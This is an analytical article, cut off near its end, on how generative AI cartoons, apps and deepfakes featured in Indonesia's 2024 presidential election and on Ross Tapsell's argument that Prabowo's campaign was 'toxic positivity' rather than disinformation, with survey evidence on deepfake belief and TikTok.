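# Ross Tapsell on AI-generated campaign content in Indonesia's 2024 presidential election

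## How was generative AI used in Indonesia's 2024 presidential campaign?

Indonesia, the world's third-largest democracy, elected a president, a vice-president, and national and regional legislators on 14 February 2024. Prabowo Subianto, a former general, won the presidency at his third attempt. He and his running mate took 58.6 percent of the vote, according to EngageMedia's *Redefining the Concept of Misinformation* (2025). Campaigns across the country used generative AI, software that produces new images, text, audio or video from a user's instructions. Katie Harbath, Meta's top election policy official until 2021, said in Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) that this was the first election in which she had seen campaigns use such tools at scale.

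Ross Tapsell, an associate professor at the Australian National University who studies media and disinformation in Southeast Asia, argues that generative AI mattered because it made a feared man likeable, rather than because it spread lies. He reached this view after years of studying disinformation, including for *Mitigating Disinformation in Southeast Asian Elections* (2020), which he wrote with Jonathan Corpus Ong for a NATO research centre. He discussed the 2024 campaign in *It's Time to Reframe Disinformation*, a commentary that the Centre for International Governance Innovation published three weeks after the vote, and again late that year in the essay *The great rebrand*.

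Three men ran for president. Anies Baswedan was a former governor of Jakarta, and Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java, was the candidate of the largest party in parliament. Prabowo was the serving defence minister. His running mate was Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the 36-year-old son of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi. Widodo was popular and implicitly backed the pair. A week before the vote, Reuters reported that Prabowo led the polls by about 20 points.

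Prabowo, then 72, was a former son-in-law of Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia for 32 years until 1998, and had commanded the army's special forces under him. The military dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied. He ran for president as a fiery nationalist in 2014 and 2019 and lost to Widodo both times, then joined Widodo's cabinet. *AI and Political Campaigns in the Indonesian Presidential Election 2024* (Prawira, Asy’ari and Alawi, 2026) attributes those defeats partly to public debate about the allegations, in particular that he was involved in the disappearance of pro-democracy activists.

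### The gemoy avatar

For 2024 Prabowo's team gave him a new persona centred on a cartoon. The campaign style became known as *gemoy*, Indonesian slang for cute or cuddly. The cartoon Prabowo has chubby cheeks and large round eyes, makes Korean-style finger hearts and cradles his cat, Bobby. The image appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers and all over social media, and some versions showed Prabowo and Gibran as small children. Tapsell also mentions posters and huge LCD screens, and notes that none of this was cheap.

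The pictures came from Midjourney, an American program that generates images from written instructions. Two of the people who made them, the artist Adriansyah and his wife, Lusi Yulistia, worked on commission. Lusi told Reuters that she only used the program to change an original photo of the candidate into "a certain theme". Midjourney's guidelines bar its use for political campaigning, and neither the company nor the campaign answered Reuters' questions about this. Chen reported for CNN in *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* that the campaign admitted, after public criticism, that it had used AI to give Prabowo his animated makeover on TikTok.

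Much of gemoy had nothing to do with AI. Prabowo danced in person, sometimes during a televised debate, and the campaign paid social media influencers to promote him. Tapsell lists the AI avatars alongside caricatures and "carefully choreographed dance moves" as parts of one professional strategy. It is hard to say how much the software itself contributed, because voters saw the cartoon along with the dancing. Anyone could see that the cartoon was a drawing, so it wasn't a trick in the usual sense, which is one reason Tapsell calls the campaign "toxic positivity" and not disinformation.

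### Apps, chatbots and an advertisement with AI children

The campaign's digital team, PRIDE, also ran a website and an app that generated images of users posing with the candidates. One scene showed the user trekking through a jungle beside Prabowo in a safari suit. People shared the images on social media, which advertised the campaign to their friends. To generate an image, users had to provide personal information. Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the researchers Nuurrianti Jalli and Maria Monica Wihardja, raised the worry that the campaign could use this data for "micro-targeting", meaning messages tailored to narrow groups of voters. Jalli and Wihardja give no evidence that it did so.

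In December 2023, the campaign's volunteer arm launched a separate platform, PrabowoGibran.ai, to help 15,000 members of what it called its "cyber troop" follow online opinion and share AI-generated art. Its coordinator told Reuters that the platform ran on OpenAI technology and in-house software. A chatbot that the Prabowo camp released the same month gave users the wrong number of pillars in Indonesia's state ideology (seven instead of five), and the campaign soon withdrew it.

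The advertisement with AI-generated children caused more trouble. It aired on television in November 2023, days before the official campaign period opened, and promoted Prabowo's pledge of free milk for elementary school pupils. The General Elections Commission forbids the use of children in political campaigns, and an activist group called Radar Demokrasi Indonesia complained to the elections supervisory agency that Prabowo's team had used child actors. The team's spokesman, Prabowo's nephew Budisatrio Djiwandono, said the advertisement complied with the ban because software had generated the children from text and no child had been hired. His statement was quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad* (2023).

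The team's answer is fair if the ban is meant only to keep politicians from exploiting real children. But if it is also meant to stop campaigns from using a child's face to win over viewers, synthetic children defeat that purpose just as well as real ones, and Chen accordingly described the advertisement as a way to "skirt" the rule. Budisatrio said he could understand if some people had mistaken the characters for real.

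Prabowo's rivals also used AI, though less visibly. Ganjar's team had a chatbot for voters and a dashboard, built with OpenAI technology, that scanned the internet to predict talking points and send alerts about the candidate. Prawira and colleagues describe Anies's campaign as rejecting generative AI on principle and paying human illustrators. That seems right for pictures but too broad overall, because the campaign launched a WhatsApp chatbot in January 2024 that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about his policies. The main difference was that Prabowo used AI to change how he looked, while Ganjar and Anies used it mostly to handle text.

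Consultant Yose Rizal said he had sold an app called Pemilu.AI to 700 legislative candidates. The app combined demographic data with material from news sites and social media to write speeches and slogans tailored to a constituency. Reuters could not confirm the sales. Nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that many of the campaign tools ran on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI's rules prohibited its use for political campaigning. OpenAI later said an initial review had found "no evidence" that its tools had been used in the election.

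### The Suharto deepfake

The most widely discussed piece of AI content came from outside Prabowo's team. In early January 2024, Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party and a candidate for the legislature, posted a deepfake video of Suharto, who had died in 2008, addressing voters. A deepfake is AI-made video, audio or imagery that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Reports differ by a day or two on when Aksa posted the video. Baharudin (2024), in *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation*, reports that he shared it on X on 7 January, while the copy on his YouTube channel, which runs for two minutes and 52 seconds, is dated 8 January. The video had 4.2 million views on X within five days and later passed 4.7 million.

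Dara Nasution, a Golkar official, told Reuters that the party had created Suharto's likeness with the image programs Midjourney and Leonardo AI, and his voice with the party's own technology and voice-cloning software from the American company ElevenLabs. The clip showed a lifelike if slightly stiff figure in a batik shirt and a black cap, speaking with Suharto's Javanese accent. It was labelled as AI-generated.

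Subadi (2024) prints the whole speech in *Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik*, a study of the ethics of AI in political advertising. The digital Suharto introduces himself as Indonesia's second president and invites viewers to choose "representatives of the people" from Golkar who can continue his dream of progress. He recalls the roads, dams and primary schools of his time in office, and credits Widodo and an earlier president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, with carrying on the work. He says he dreams of modern schools for AI and cybersecurity, stable food prices and an end to the hoarding of rice. He doesn't mention his government's human rights record or Prabowo, and he closes by asking viewers to vote for Golkar on 14 February.

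The last omission matters because some accounts treat the video as part of Prabowo's campaign. Prabowo's own party is Gerindra. Golkar, the party of Suharto's regime, had no presidential candidate of its own in 2024 and backed him. Columbia Political Review's *The Dark Side of Generative AI in Prabowo Subianto’s Presidential Campaign* (2024) blurs the distinction by calling Golkar the party for which Prabowo was the frontrunner. The video asked for votes in the legislative election, which took place on the same day as the presidential one. It may well have helped Prabowo by improving the image of Suharto, his former father-in-law, but that would have been a side effect.

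Some viewers made the connection themselves. One thanked Suharto and promised that his son-in-law Prabowo would carry on his ideals. This was among 305 comments on the video that Subadi collected from Aksa's social media accounts on 12 January and sorted into 134 negative, 131 neutral and 40 positive. Subadi gives the comment as an example of both a neutral and a positive response, so the sorting was loose and the totals are best treated as rough. Even so, responses differed greatly between platforms. On X, 65 of the 100 sampled comments were negative and one was positive, while on Instagram 42 were negative and 21 were positive.

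Aksa said that he had made the video "to remind us how important our votes are", and added that as a member of Golkar he was proud of Suharto for developing the country. Nasution called the clips "positive messages". Many X users thought it indecent to make a dead man campaign, and one wrote that the country was reviving dead dictators "to fool and scare us into votes". Gugum Ridho Putra, the coordinator of the election advocacy group TAPP, was more concerned about future uses of AI. He warned in BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* that it could become a tool of "unlimited political propaganda" and that campaigns could use it to mislead voters. The election commission had no rules on AI at the time.

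The complaint about decency applies even if the video fooled no one, and it can hardly have been meant to, since Suharto's death was so well known. Anton Pratama, a 55-year-old retired officer who grew up under Suharto, told CNN he feared that Suharto and his ideology were becoming popular again, not that people would believe Suharto was still alive. Tapsell has a similar concern about Prabowo's cartoon, but he is not known to have commented on the Suharto video. *The great rebrand* does not mention it, and he does not speak in the episode of The Conversation's podcast that discusses it.

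### How many voters believed the deepfakes

Two other deepfakes were closer to deception in the ordinary sense. One used AI to alter a real speech Prabowo had given in Indonesian so that he appeared to speak fluent Arabic, which would have impressed many Muslim voters. The other was an audio recording, set to video, in which Surya Paloh, the chairman of a party that backed Anies, appeared to scold Anies as if Anies were his subordinate.

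The best evidence on how voters received them comes from a survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Interviewers spoke face to face with 2,020 eligible voters across 34 provinces in November 2023, and with 1,919 of them again on 2–9 February 2024, just before the vote. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) report the results for the Arabic speech and the Paloh recording in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, and the Fulcrum article adds a figure for Suharto.

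| Deepfake | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |
| Surya Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Suharto endorsing Golkar | not reported | 14.5% |

More people believed the Arabic speech was real (28.2 percent) than had seen it before the survey (18.6 percent), because the interviewers played the clips to every respondent and then asked whether the event had really happened. The belief figures therefore include people who first saw a clip in the interview. For the Arabic speech, they make up at least 9.6 percent of the sample. The 28.2 percent figure thus estimates how many Indonesians would find the clip convincing if they were shown it. During the campaign, it can have misled at most the 18.6 percent who had seen it.

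The Suharto figure needs more care because the questionnaire that Muhtadi and Wihardja print has no question about that video, and Fulcrum does not say how many people had already seen it. Taken at face value, the figure means that about one voter in seven thought Suharto, who had been dead for sixteen years, had endorsed a party. Some of them may have mistaken the clip for old footage or misunderstood the question.

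Fulcrum also states that 60 to 75 percent of respondents "could identify" the deepfakes. This is a generous reading, because the printed questions offered a choice between "yes, it did happen" and "doubtful", and a person can doubt a clip without suspecting that AI made it.

Belief varied with political preference. In both survey rounds, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each pair of candidates. Muhtadi and Wihardja tested whether the November ratings predicted belief in February, after allowing for age, gender, income, education and religion. The more inclined people were to vote for Anies, the less likely they were to believe that Paloh had scolded him, a result statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. People who leaned towards Anies or Ganjar were also less likely to believe that Prabowo spoke Arabic, but this evidence was weaker, reaching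 only the 85 percent level. Leaning towards Prabowo made no difference to belief in either claim.

When Muhtadi and Wihardja used the February ratings instead, the pattern was stronger, and Prabowo's supporters were now more likely to believe in the Arabic speech. But those ratings were collected in the same interview as the beliefs, so they cannot show whether voters believed the clip because they liked Prabowo or liked him a little more because of the clip. The November ratings resolve this for the Paloh recording, which spread in January. They are less useful for the Arabic speech, because the communications ministry had declared it a hoax on 9 November, eight days before the first interviews began, and some respondents could have seen it before they gave any rating.

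People who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either clip than people who had not completed primary school. Internet access made people more likely to have come across the clips but did not affect whether they believed them.

These questions suit a deepfake, which contains a claim that is either true or false. They would make little sense for the gemoy cartoon, because it shows no event that a respondent could believe or doubt. Jalli and Wihardja concede that the effect of such images on voters is "more difficult to judge", and the survey did not try to measure it.

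## Why does Tapsell call the campaign toxic positivity and not disinformation?

The gemoy cartoon makes no claim that people could believe or doubt, which is a problem for fact-checkers as well as pollsters. Tapsell's argument starts from that problem. Disinformation usually means false or misleading information spread deliberately, and Indonesia's fact-checkers had good reason to expect a lot of it in 2024. *When They Go Low, We Go Lower*, Tapsell's New York Times article from the week of the 2019 election, described record negative campaigning, and sometimes outright disinformation, by both Widodo's side and Prabowo's. EngageMedia recalls that false stories in earlier elections had played on hostility towards Chinese migrant workers, communists, Shia Muslims and LGBT people.

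Fact-checkers and campaign groups prepared for deepfakes and lies, but Prabowo's team used openly artificial cartoons. *The great rebrand* argues that these were meant to make the candidate likeable and the election fun, not to lie explicitly. The cartoons still gave voters a pleasant character to think about instead of a commander accused of serious abuses. Sorting content into "fake" and "true" misses that substitution, so Tapsell wants analysts to ask how people produce information, whom it serves and how it comes to count as knowledge.

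In a March 2024 commentary for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), which CIGI (2024) quoted in its newsletter, Tapsell called Prabowo's campaign "a fake campaign without fake news" and wrote that its AI served to "sanitize discourse rather than muddy it". He meant that the AI removed unpleasant subjects from discussion, rather than spreading so many falsehoods that people lost track of what was true.

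"Toxic positivity" fits Prabowo's campaign better than it fits the election as a whole, because false stories still circulated widely. CekFakta, a fact-checking project of 25 press institutions, checked 2,268 items between January and 20 April 2024, about twice its daily rate in 2023. Its coordinator attributed the rise to the presidential election and a row over the vote-counting application Sirekap. But Septiaji Eko Nugraha, the chairman of the anti-hoax group Mafindo, said there had been some audio and video deepfakes but nothing serious. Both men were speaking at a fact-checkers' conference in May 2024, which the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI) helped to organise and described in its *Ross Tapsell*.

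### What makes the positivity toxic

The political use of the term goes back to the Philippines. Nicole Curato, a political sociologist, applied it to the presidential campaign of Ferdinand Marcos Jr. in a March 2022 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. Marcos's father had ruled the country for two decades, and his regime detained, tortured and killed thousands of people. Courts later ordered the return of more than $10 billion in hidden wealth.

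Marcos Jr. called for unity in every speech and named his electoral alliance the Uniteam. Curato thought this clever because it made anyone who brought up torture or stolen money seem to be dividing the nation. His main opponent, Vice-President Leni Robredo, called him a liar, and his side portrayed her as bitter. His supporters would smile and answer "Respect my opinion" when critics told them they had believed lies.

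Curato linked this to the culture of social media influencers, in which people celebrate a confident outlook, dismiss critical arguments as "bad vibes" and deny the brutal parts of the past. Marcos used video blogs and friendly celebrities. The essay does not mention AI.

Tapsell describes the same mechanism in Indonesia. He defines toxic positivity as making non-stop positivity the norm, so that people reject criticism of the system and promote "unity" and "harmony" instead. Prabowo told crowds that Indonesians must get along and must not suspect, ridicule or slander one another. A campaign official called gemoy "an oasis" for voters tired of attacks.

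That was probably a relief after 2019, and it made the strategy hard to oppose. In the last days before the vote, activists and scholars released *Dirty Vote*, a two-hour documentary about fraudulent election practices. Prabowo's team immediately called it *fitnah*, or slander. Mafindo's stated mission is to make social media and society "positive" and so strengthen national stability, and Tapsell asks how such a group could criticise a campaign that promoted the same things.

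### Softfakes

Tapsell uses "toxic positivity" for a whole style of campaigning and "softfakes" for the pictures themselves. The latter term comes from Rumman Chowdhury, the US Science Envoy for Artificial Intelligence, who used it in an article in early 2024. A softfake is AI-made content that a campaign uses to make its own candidate appealing. Chowdhury advised voters to learn to spot altered media and to resist the urge to find candidates' softfakes "funny" or "cute". The second piece of advice is more relevant to gemoy, because nobody hid the use of AI and so spotting it would not protect voters.

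A campaign can have toxic positivity without softfakes, as Marcos's did in 2022. Softfakes can also appear without toxic positivity, if the term is used as loosely as in DW's *Fact check* (2024), which applies it to openly artificial campaign content in general. One of its examples is a plainly artificial video by the far-right German party AfD, meant to frighten people by contrasting a blond man checking his ballot paper with a group of veiled women.

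Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, give softfakes a place in a wider scheme. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, among them fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The fact-checkers and officials had expected deceptive deepfakes and saw relatively few. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether the creator made the use of AI obvious and whether the portrayal was flattering:

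| | Flattering | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| AI use obvious | Soft fake | Deep roast |
| AI use hidden | Auth fake | Deepfake |

A deep roast is a mocking parody. An auth fake is a portrayal the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language. "Deepfake" is used more narrowly here than usual, for only hidden and hostile uses. The gemoy cartoon is clearly a soft fake.

Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant in India, told Daepp and colleagues that his team had made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI-generated. He said that people who understood the narrative did not care whether the image was real, and the message still got through. Being open about the use of AI also lowered the legal and reputational risk to creators. This is the best direct evidence that campaigners make content look obviously artificial on purpose, though it comes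 from India, and Prabowo's team may have had other reasons.

Flattering cartoons were common in the United States as well. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, classified 70 examples from the 2024 presidential election and found that 43.5 percent were unrealistic and flattering. Only 11.6 percent were realistic and hostile, the kind most people imagine when they hear "deepfake". The sample is small and comes from a database of known incidents, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what voters saw.

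Some scholars dislike the word "softfake" because it makes the practice sound harmless. In a 2026 article, Pawelec and Łabuz argue that such content has great potential to manipulate and deceive, and that accepting the term could make the public and politicians indifferent and so obstruct regulation. The uses that worry them include likeable depictions of candidates and endorsements by dead people. Their objection applies only weakly to Tapsell, because he cites the term as a warning and calls the wider strategy toxic.

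The worry about regulation is better founded. Nearly half of US states have laws on AI-generated election content, but Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, point out that these laws mainly cover "materially deceptive" material. An obvious cartoon would normally fall outside that category. They ran detection software on text and images from the campaigns of 12,977 US candidates and found that AI content rose significantly between 2023 and 2025 and that campaigns often did not disclose it. Their count includes ordinary campaign text, so it does not show how much of the growth came from softfakes.

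### How Tapsell's view changed

In March 2024 Tapsell wanted to "reframe" disinformation, which suggests he meant to keep the word but change what it covers. Two months later he gave the keynote at the fact-checkers' conference in Palembang. According to AJI, he urged fact-checkers to shift attention from hate speech to the more serious problem of government propaganda, and said that Prabowo's campaign would "redefine disinformation".

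In the speech, Tapsell also distinguished between the two countries. Marcos had used TikTok to present a falsified account of his father's presidency, and Tapsell said, "This is clearly disinformation." Prabowo and other members of the New Order elite, who had held power under Suharto, had not tried to rewrite history. Tapsell accused both candidates of toxic positivity, so Marcos's campaign fits both labels, while Prabowo's fits only toxic positivity.

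Unlike the gemoy cartoon, the Philippine material contains claims that a fact-checker could test. An article in Melbourne Asia Review describes coordinated campaigns suggesting that the Marcos family's wealth came from legitimate sources, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the court orders.

Tapsell's distinction between toxic positivity and disinformation was less clear by the end of 2024. In *The great rebrand*, he writes that Prabowo's makeover belongs to a trend of campaigning that "whitewashes past crimes". This seems to conflict with his statement in May that Prabowo had not rewritten history. The two are compatible if rewriting means making false claims about the past and whitewashing means distracting voters from it, but Tapsell does not say this explicitly. The Suharto deepfake shows how small the difference can be, because it praised real roads and schools but left out the abuses.

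His use of "disinformation" also varied. In the essay he says that campaigns like gemoy do not fit "textbook definitions" of it, but that disinformation "has many faces". In December 2024 he told Qureshi (2024), who interviewed him for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, that disinformation is "essentially a form of propaganda". That definition is wide enough to easily include gemoy.

The latest version of Tapsell's argument largely drops the word "disinformation". It appears in a paper he wrote with Curato, who presented it at the London School of Economics on 4 February 2026, and is summarised in LSE's *Beyond disinformation* (2026). The paper treats toxic positivity as an influence operation, a category that doesn't depend on whether the content is false. It defines an influence operation as a strategic intervention that captures attention, gets people to engage and steers political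 behaviour through emotions, narratives and the interactive features of each platform.

The two scholars observed rallies, conducted interviews and systematically monitored TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram during the 2022 Philippine and 2024 Indonesian elections. They argue that Marcos's appeals to unity and healing presented historical abuses as grievances to set aside. In Indonesia, AI imagery, dance trends and popular culture softened Prabowo's military associations. In their view, disinformation alone cannot explain why the two campaigns had such emotional appeal. These methods can show how a campaign worked and how its supporters took it up, but not how many people it persuaded.

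EngageMedia had already called gemoy an influence operation in 2025, but avoided the word "propaganda" because it is so broad that propaganda is hard to distinguish from advertising, marketing and public relations.

### Other campaigns that flatter and entertain

One objection is that every campaign tries to make its candidate look good. Indonesian parties have used entertainment to do so for decades. EngageMedia notes that Golkar's 1971 campaign involved 324 artists and a rival party recruited the popular singer Rhoma Irama in 1977. Tapsell himself finds features of toxic positivity in both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 campaigns.

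Tapsell does not say which features he means, and Trump is an awkward example. DW reports that during that campaign Trump posted an AI-generated picture meant to show Harris addressing a communist-style crowd. If his campaign counts as toxic positivity, the term can hardly require constant cheerfulness.

Tapsell and Curato can reply that flattery alone does not make a campaign toxic. Marcos and Prabowo each had a grave past to escape, their own or their family's. Both presented criticism as an offence against unity and avoided people likely to ask about the past. According to the summary of their joint paper, Tapsell and Curato are concerned with how campaigns influence what citizens think they "can and cannot" question in politics. A candidate who dances but also answers hard questions would not be running a toxic campaign by this standard.

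That distinction is reasonable, but it is one of degree, and neither scholar says how much evasion is needed. The term "influence operation" makes the problem worse, because most competent campaigns try to capture attention and steer behaviour through emotion. It is therefore open to the same complaint EngageMedia made about "propaganda".

Other researchers often use "influence operation" for organised online manipulation. *Towards the Comparative Study of Domestic Influence Operations* (2026) draws on 78 interviews with industry insiders about "cyber troops" in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. The term fits paid buzzers, people hired to promote or attack politicians on social media, but not a billboard with the candidate's name on it. Its meaning may be widening, because an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs describes new operations in Southeast Asia whose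 organisers are open about their goals and identities.

### Why an untrue image might not be disinformation

Tapsell writes that Prabowo is neither cute nor cuddly and that his gemoy image "by no means represents the truth". If disinformation includes misleading information, a campaign that deliberately spreads a misleading image would seem to qualify, so it is fair to ask why Tapsell doesn't call it that.

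Tapsell calls the campaign toxic positivity rather than disinformation because it did not explicitly lie. It created a false impression of Prabowo without making a false statement that fact-checkers could test. Whether he is cuddly is a judgement about his character. Some of Tapsell's evidence that the image was untrue also comes from after the election, when Prabowo took his new ministers to a three-day boot camp at a military academy, so fact-checkers could not have cited it in January 2024.

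This explains why fact-checking failed, but it is a weaker explanation of why "disinformation" is the wrong word. Other writers use different terms for much the same events. In *Indonesia's election year looking back*, the anthropologist Yatun Sastramidjaja calls the strategy "misinformation without disinformation". The phrase is confusing because misinformation usually means falsehoods that people spread without intending to deceive, and the gemoy campaign was carefully planned. EngageMedia mentions "missedinformation", a word coined for the missing history that leaves young people without context for events they did not witness.

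Tapsell's view is close to that of Ika Ningtyas, fact-checking coordinator at the Indonesian media group Tempo. She told Rappler, a Philippine news site, that the candidates' efforts to shape their own images overshadowed disinformation and hate speech, which were still present in 2024.

The American think tank CSIS disagrees more directly. Its *Democracy in the Digital Age* says buzzers and misinformation were "instrumental in electing Prabowo" and allowed him to sanitise criticism. If "misinformation" includes the friendly makeover, the disagreement is mostly about words. If it means false claims, CSIS needs evidence that they helped Prabowo. It cites a 2023 survey in which 42.3 percent of respondents believed some disinformation about the coming election, such as claims of foreign interference, but the survey does not show which candidate those beliefs helped.

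A narrow definition of disinformation gives officials less room to prosecute critics, although Tapsell does not use this argument to defend his choice of words. He told Qureshi that Southeast Asian governments use laws against fake news to suppress dissent, and that the key issue is who decides what is fake. A 2018 Malaysian law defined fake news as "news which is false or fake". In Indonesia, government critics, particularly activists and journalists, have faced charges under the law on electronic information. If misleading images counted as disinformation, officials could use such laws against a satirical cartoon of the president as easily as against a flattering one.

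### What AI added

Hired illustrators, like those who worked for Anies, could have drawn a chubby general with a cat without AI. Curato's description of Marcos's winning 2022 campaign doesn't mention AI. Even for deception, older tools remain more common. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* cites a count of known misinformation about the 2024 US election in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

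Toxic positivity does not depend on AI, which limits how much of Prabowo's makeover one can credit to the software. AI also did not make the campaign cheap, because a campaign has to pay for posters, screens and influencers whether or not AI makes the images.

Daepp and colleagues found that AI helped political creators mainly by making them more efficient, because people could already make convincing fakes by other means. Creators used it to work in languages they did not speak, to vary their posts so that spam was harder to detect, and to turn text or still images into video. Video is the most relevant to gemoy, since the campaign relied heavily on TikTok. An undisguised cartoon did not need to evade detection, but doing so could have helped buzzers who were promoting it.

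The campaign's app, which put users into pictures with the candidates, is a better example of something illustrators could not have done. Artists could have drawn one appealing Prabowo for everyone, but not a personalized picture for every supporter who asked.

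## Did the cartoon persona and TikTok win over young voters?

Young Indonesians backed Prabowo in large numbers, but there is no good evidence that the cartoon or TikTok won them over. During the campaign his support grew about as fast among older voters as among younger ones, and the growth came from people who approved of President Widodo.

Young voters mattered because about 52 percent of eligible voters were 40 or younger, according to population figures in *Peta Elektoral di Akhir Masa Kampanye* (2024), a report by the Jakarta polling firm Indikator Politik Indonesia. They also seem to have voted at a higher rate than older people. In *Assessing Prabowo-Gibran’s Victory*, Muhtadi and Muslim (2024) analysed the same firm's exit poll of 2,975 voters and put Gen Z and millennials at 53 percent of the electorate and 58.7 percent in the exit poll. They call the second figure a turnout rate,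 but the comparison only makes sense if it is a share of the people who voted.

### Tapsell's account of the mechanism

According to Tapsell, Prabowo's team believed that Indonesians, especially younger ones, were avoiding politics because it had become so divisive. The campaign offered them something cute and *santuy* (relaxed) instead. TikTok suited this approach because its short videos follow dance and music trends, and Tapsell calls the platform "crucial" to spreading the new image.

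The campaign also needed people to spread its videos. During Widodo's decade in power, influencers and buzzers promoted the president online and attacked his critics. Tapsell thinks this helped Widodo keep an approval rating of around 80 percent, even when Indonesia was the epicentre of the Covid-19 pandemic. Once Widodo backed Prabowo, the campaign could use this network, and it also spent its own money on it. Influencers publicised Prabowo's meetings with Widodo to make Prabowo more electable, and some so-called palace influencers worked for the campaign. Widodo's backing gave the campaign much of its online reach, so the TikTok explanation overlaps with the explanation that Widodo's support won the election.

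Prabowo's reach on TikTok was large. Posts tagged #Prabowo drew some 19 billion views, and one count for the week of 16–22 January 2024 found 376 million interactions. But Indonesia has a little over 200 million voters, so 19 billion views comes to more than 90 for each of them. The total includes views by children, repeat views by fans and views by people who scroll past after a moment. Prabowo's critics can also use his hashtag. Neither number measures how many voters watched or how many changed their minds.

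### The survey figures

Tapsell relies mainly on surveys from a month before the election, and does not name the pollster. It was almost certainly the same Jakarta firm. Indikator Politik Indonesia's *Efek Elektoral Debat Capres* (2024) combines face-to-face interviews with 1,200 people on 10–16 January and phone interviews with 1,221 people on 13–14 January. Most of the figures match:

| | Tapsell | Indikator Politik Indonesia |
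|---|---|---|
| Had heard of gemoy | 60% | 63.3% |
| Liked it, among those who had heard of it | over 70% | 66.5% |
| Would vote Prabowo-Gibran: daily TikTok users | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Weekly TikTok users | over 57% | 57.4% (phone poll: people who got political news from TikTok) |
| Television viewers | 48% | 48.8% (daily viewers) |
| Daily X users | 40% | 40.9% |

Tapsell's two gemoy figures differ slightly from the pollster's, so he may have taken them from another survey or rounded loosely. Both sets of figures give the same total. On his, at least 42 percent of all respondents had heard of gemoy and liked it (70 percent of 60 percent). However, the interviewers asked about the nickname "Gemoy", not about the cartoon or the videos.

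The comparison with X is almost worthless. Only 4.2 percent of respondents, about 50 people at most, used X every day. In the phone poll, 57.2 percent of those who got political news from X supported Prabowo, almost the same share as for TikTok. Muhtadi and Muslim also suspect that middle-class Prabowo supporters who were active on X tended to hide their choice, which would make the 40 percent figure too low.

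Tapsell is right that more people in the phone poll named TikTok as a source of political information than any other social media platform, but its lead over Facebook, 25.6 percent to 24.8 percent, was well within the margin of error. Television was far ahead of both at 53 percent.

### Why TikTok users might favour Prabowo anyway

TikTok users are younger than other people, and younger people favoured Prabowo. That alone would make him more popular among TikTok users, even if no video had changed anyone's mind.

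An invented example shows how. Suppose 60 percent of young voters and 40 percent of older voters back a candidate, whatever they watch. Young people are 80 percent of TikTok users and 30 percent of non-users. Support is then:

- among TikTok users, 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 percent
- among non-users, 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 percent

The candidate is ten points more popular among TikTok users, although TikTok has had no effect at all.

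In January, Indikator Politik Indonesia found that 61.6 percent of daily TikTok users supported Prabowo, against 43.9 percent of people who never used it, a gap of nearly 18 points. Support also varied with age, from 71.6 percent among people aged 26 or under to 34.6 percent among those aged 59 or over. The pollster did not publish the ages of TikTok users. If the daily users had been the youngest respondents and the non-users the oldest, age alone would have produced a gap of about 24 points. TikTok use is very unlikely to follow age that closely, so age probably explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

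The remainder could still have other causes. People who already liked Prabowo had more reason to watch his videos, and TikTok tends to recommend more of what people watch. A similar problem affects the gemoy figures. Prabowo had 53.4 percent support among people who had heard the nickname and 40.2 percent among people who had not, but his rivals' campaigns give reason to doubt that the nickname caused the gap. Anies held question-and-answer events called Desak Anies, which RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, describes as an attempt at dialogue with younger voters. Ganjar stayed overnight in ordinary people's homes.

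| Campaign feature | Had heard of it | Candidate's support among those who had | Among those who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabowo's gemoy nickname | 63.3% | 53.4% | 40.2% |
| Desak Anies | 17.5% | 48.8% | 18.9% |
| Ganjar's home stays | 20.8% | 37.8% | 17.3% |

These gaps probably arise because a candidate's supporters hear more about what he is doing. If the gaps measured persuasion, Desak Anies would have been by far the most persuasive of the three, yet Anies lost badly. The better argument for Gemoy's importance is that it reached about three times as many people as either rival's effort.

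An earlier survey, Indikator Politik Indonesia's *Dinamika Elektoral di Tingkat Nasional dan 13 Provinsi Kunci* (2024), covered social media as a whole. It found that 42.7 percent of respondents had seen Prabowo and Gibran on social media, and 52 percent of those supported them. Among respondents who had seen no candidate there, 45.4 percent supported the pair, who still led easily. Even if social media caused the whole 6.6-point difference, it would have added only about 3 points to their national total (42.7 percent of 6.6).

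That is a rough estimate and could be too low. Prabowo was weaker in cities, where people probably see more political content online, so the simple comparison may hide some of the support he gained through social media. People who never saw the videos could also have heard about them from friends or on television.

### When the young moved to Prabowo

Polls taken over time are more useful than a single comparison. The table shows support for Prabowo and Gibran in two face-to-face surveys by Indikator Politik Indonesia, with all figures taken from the firm's February report. The first survey took place just after Gibran joined the ticket, about a month before the official campaign opened on 28 November. The second ended ten days before the vote.

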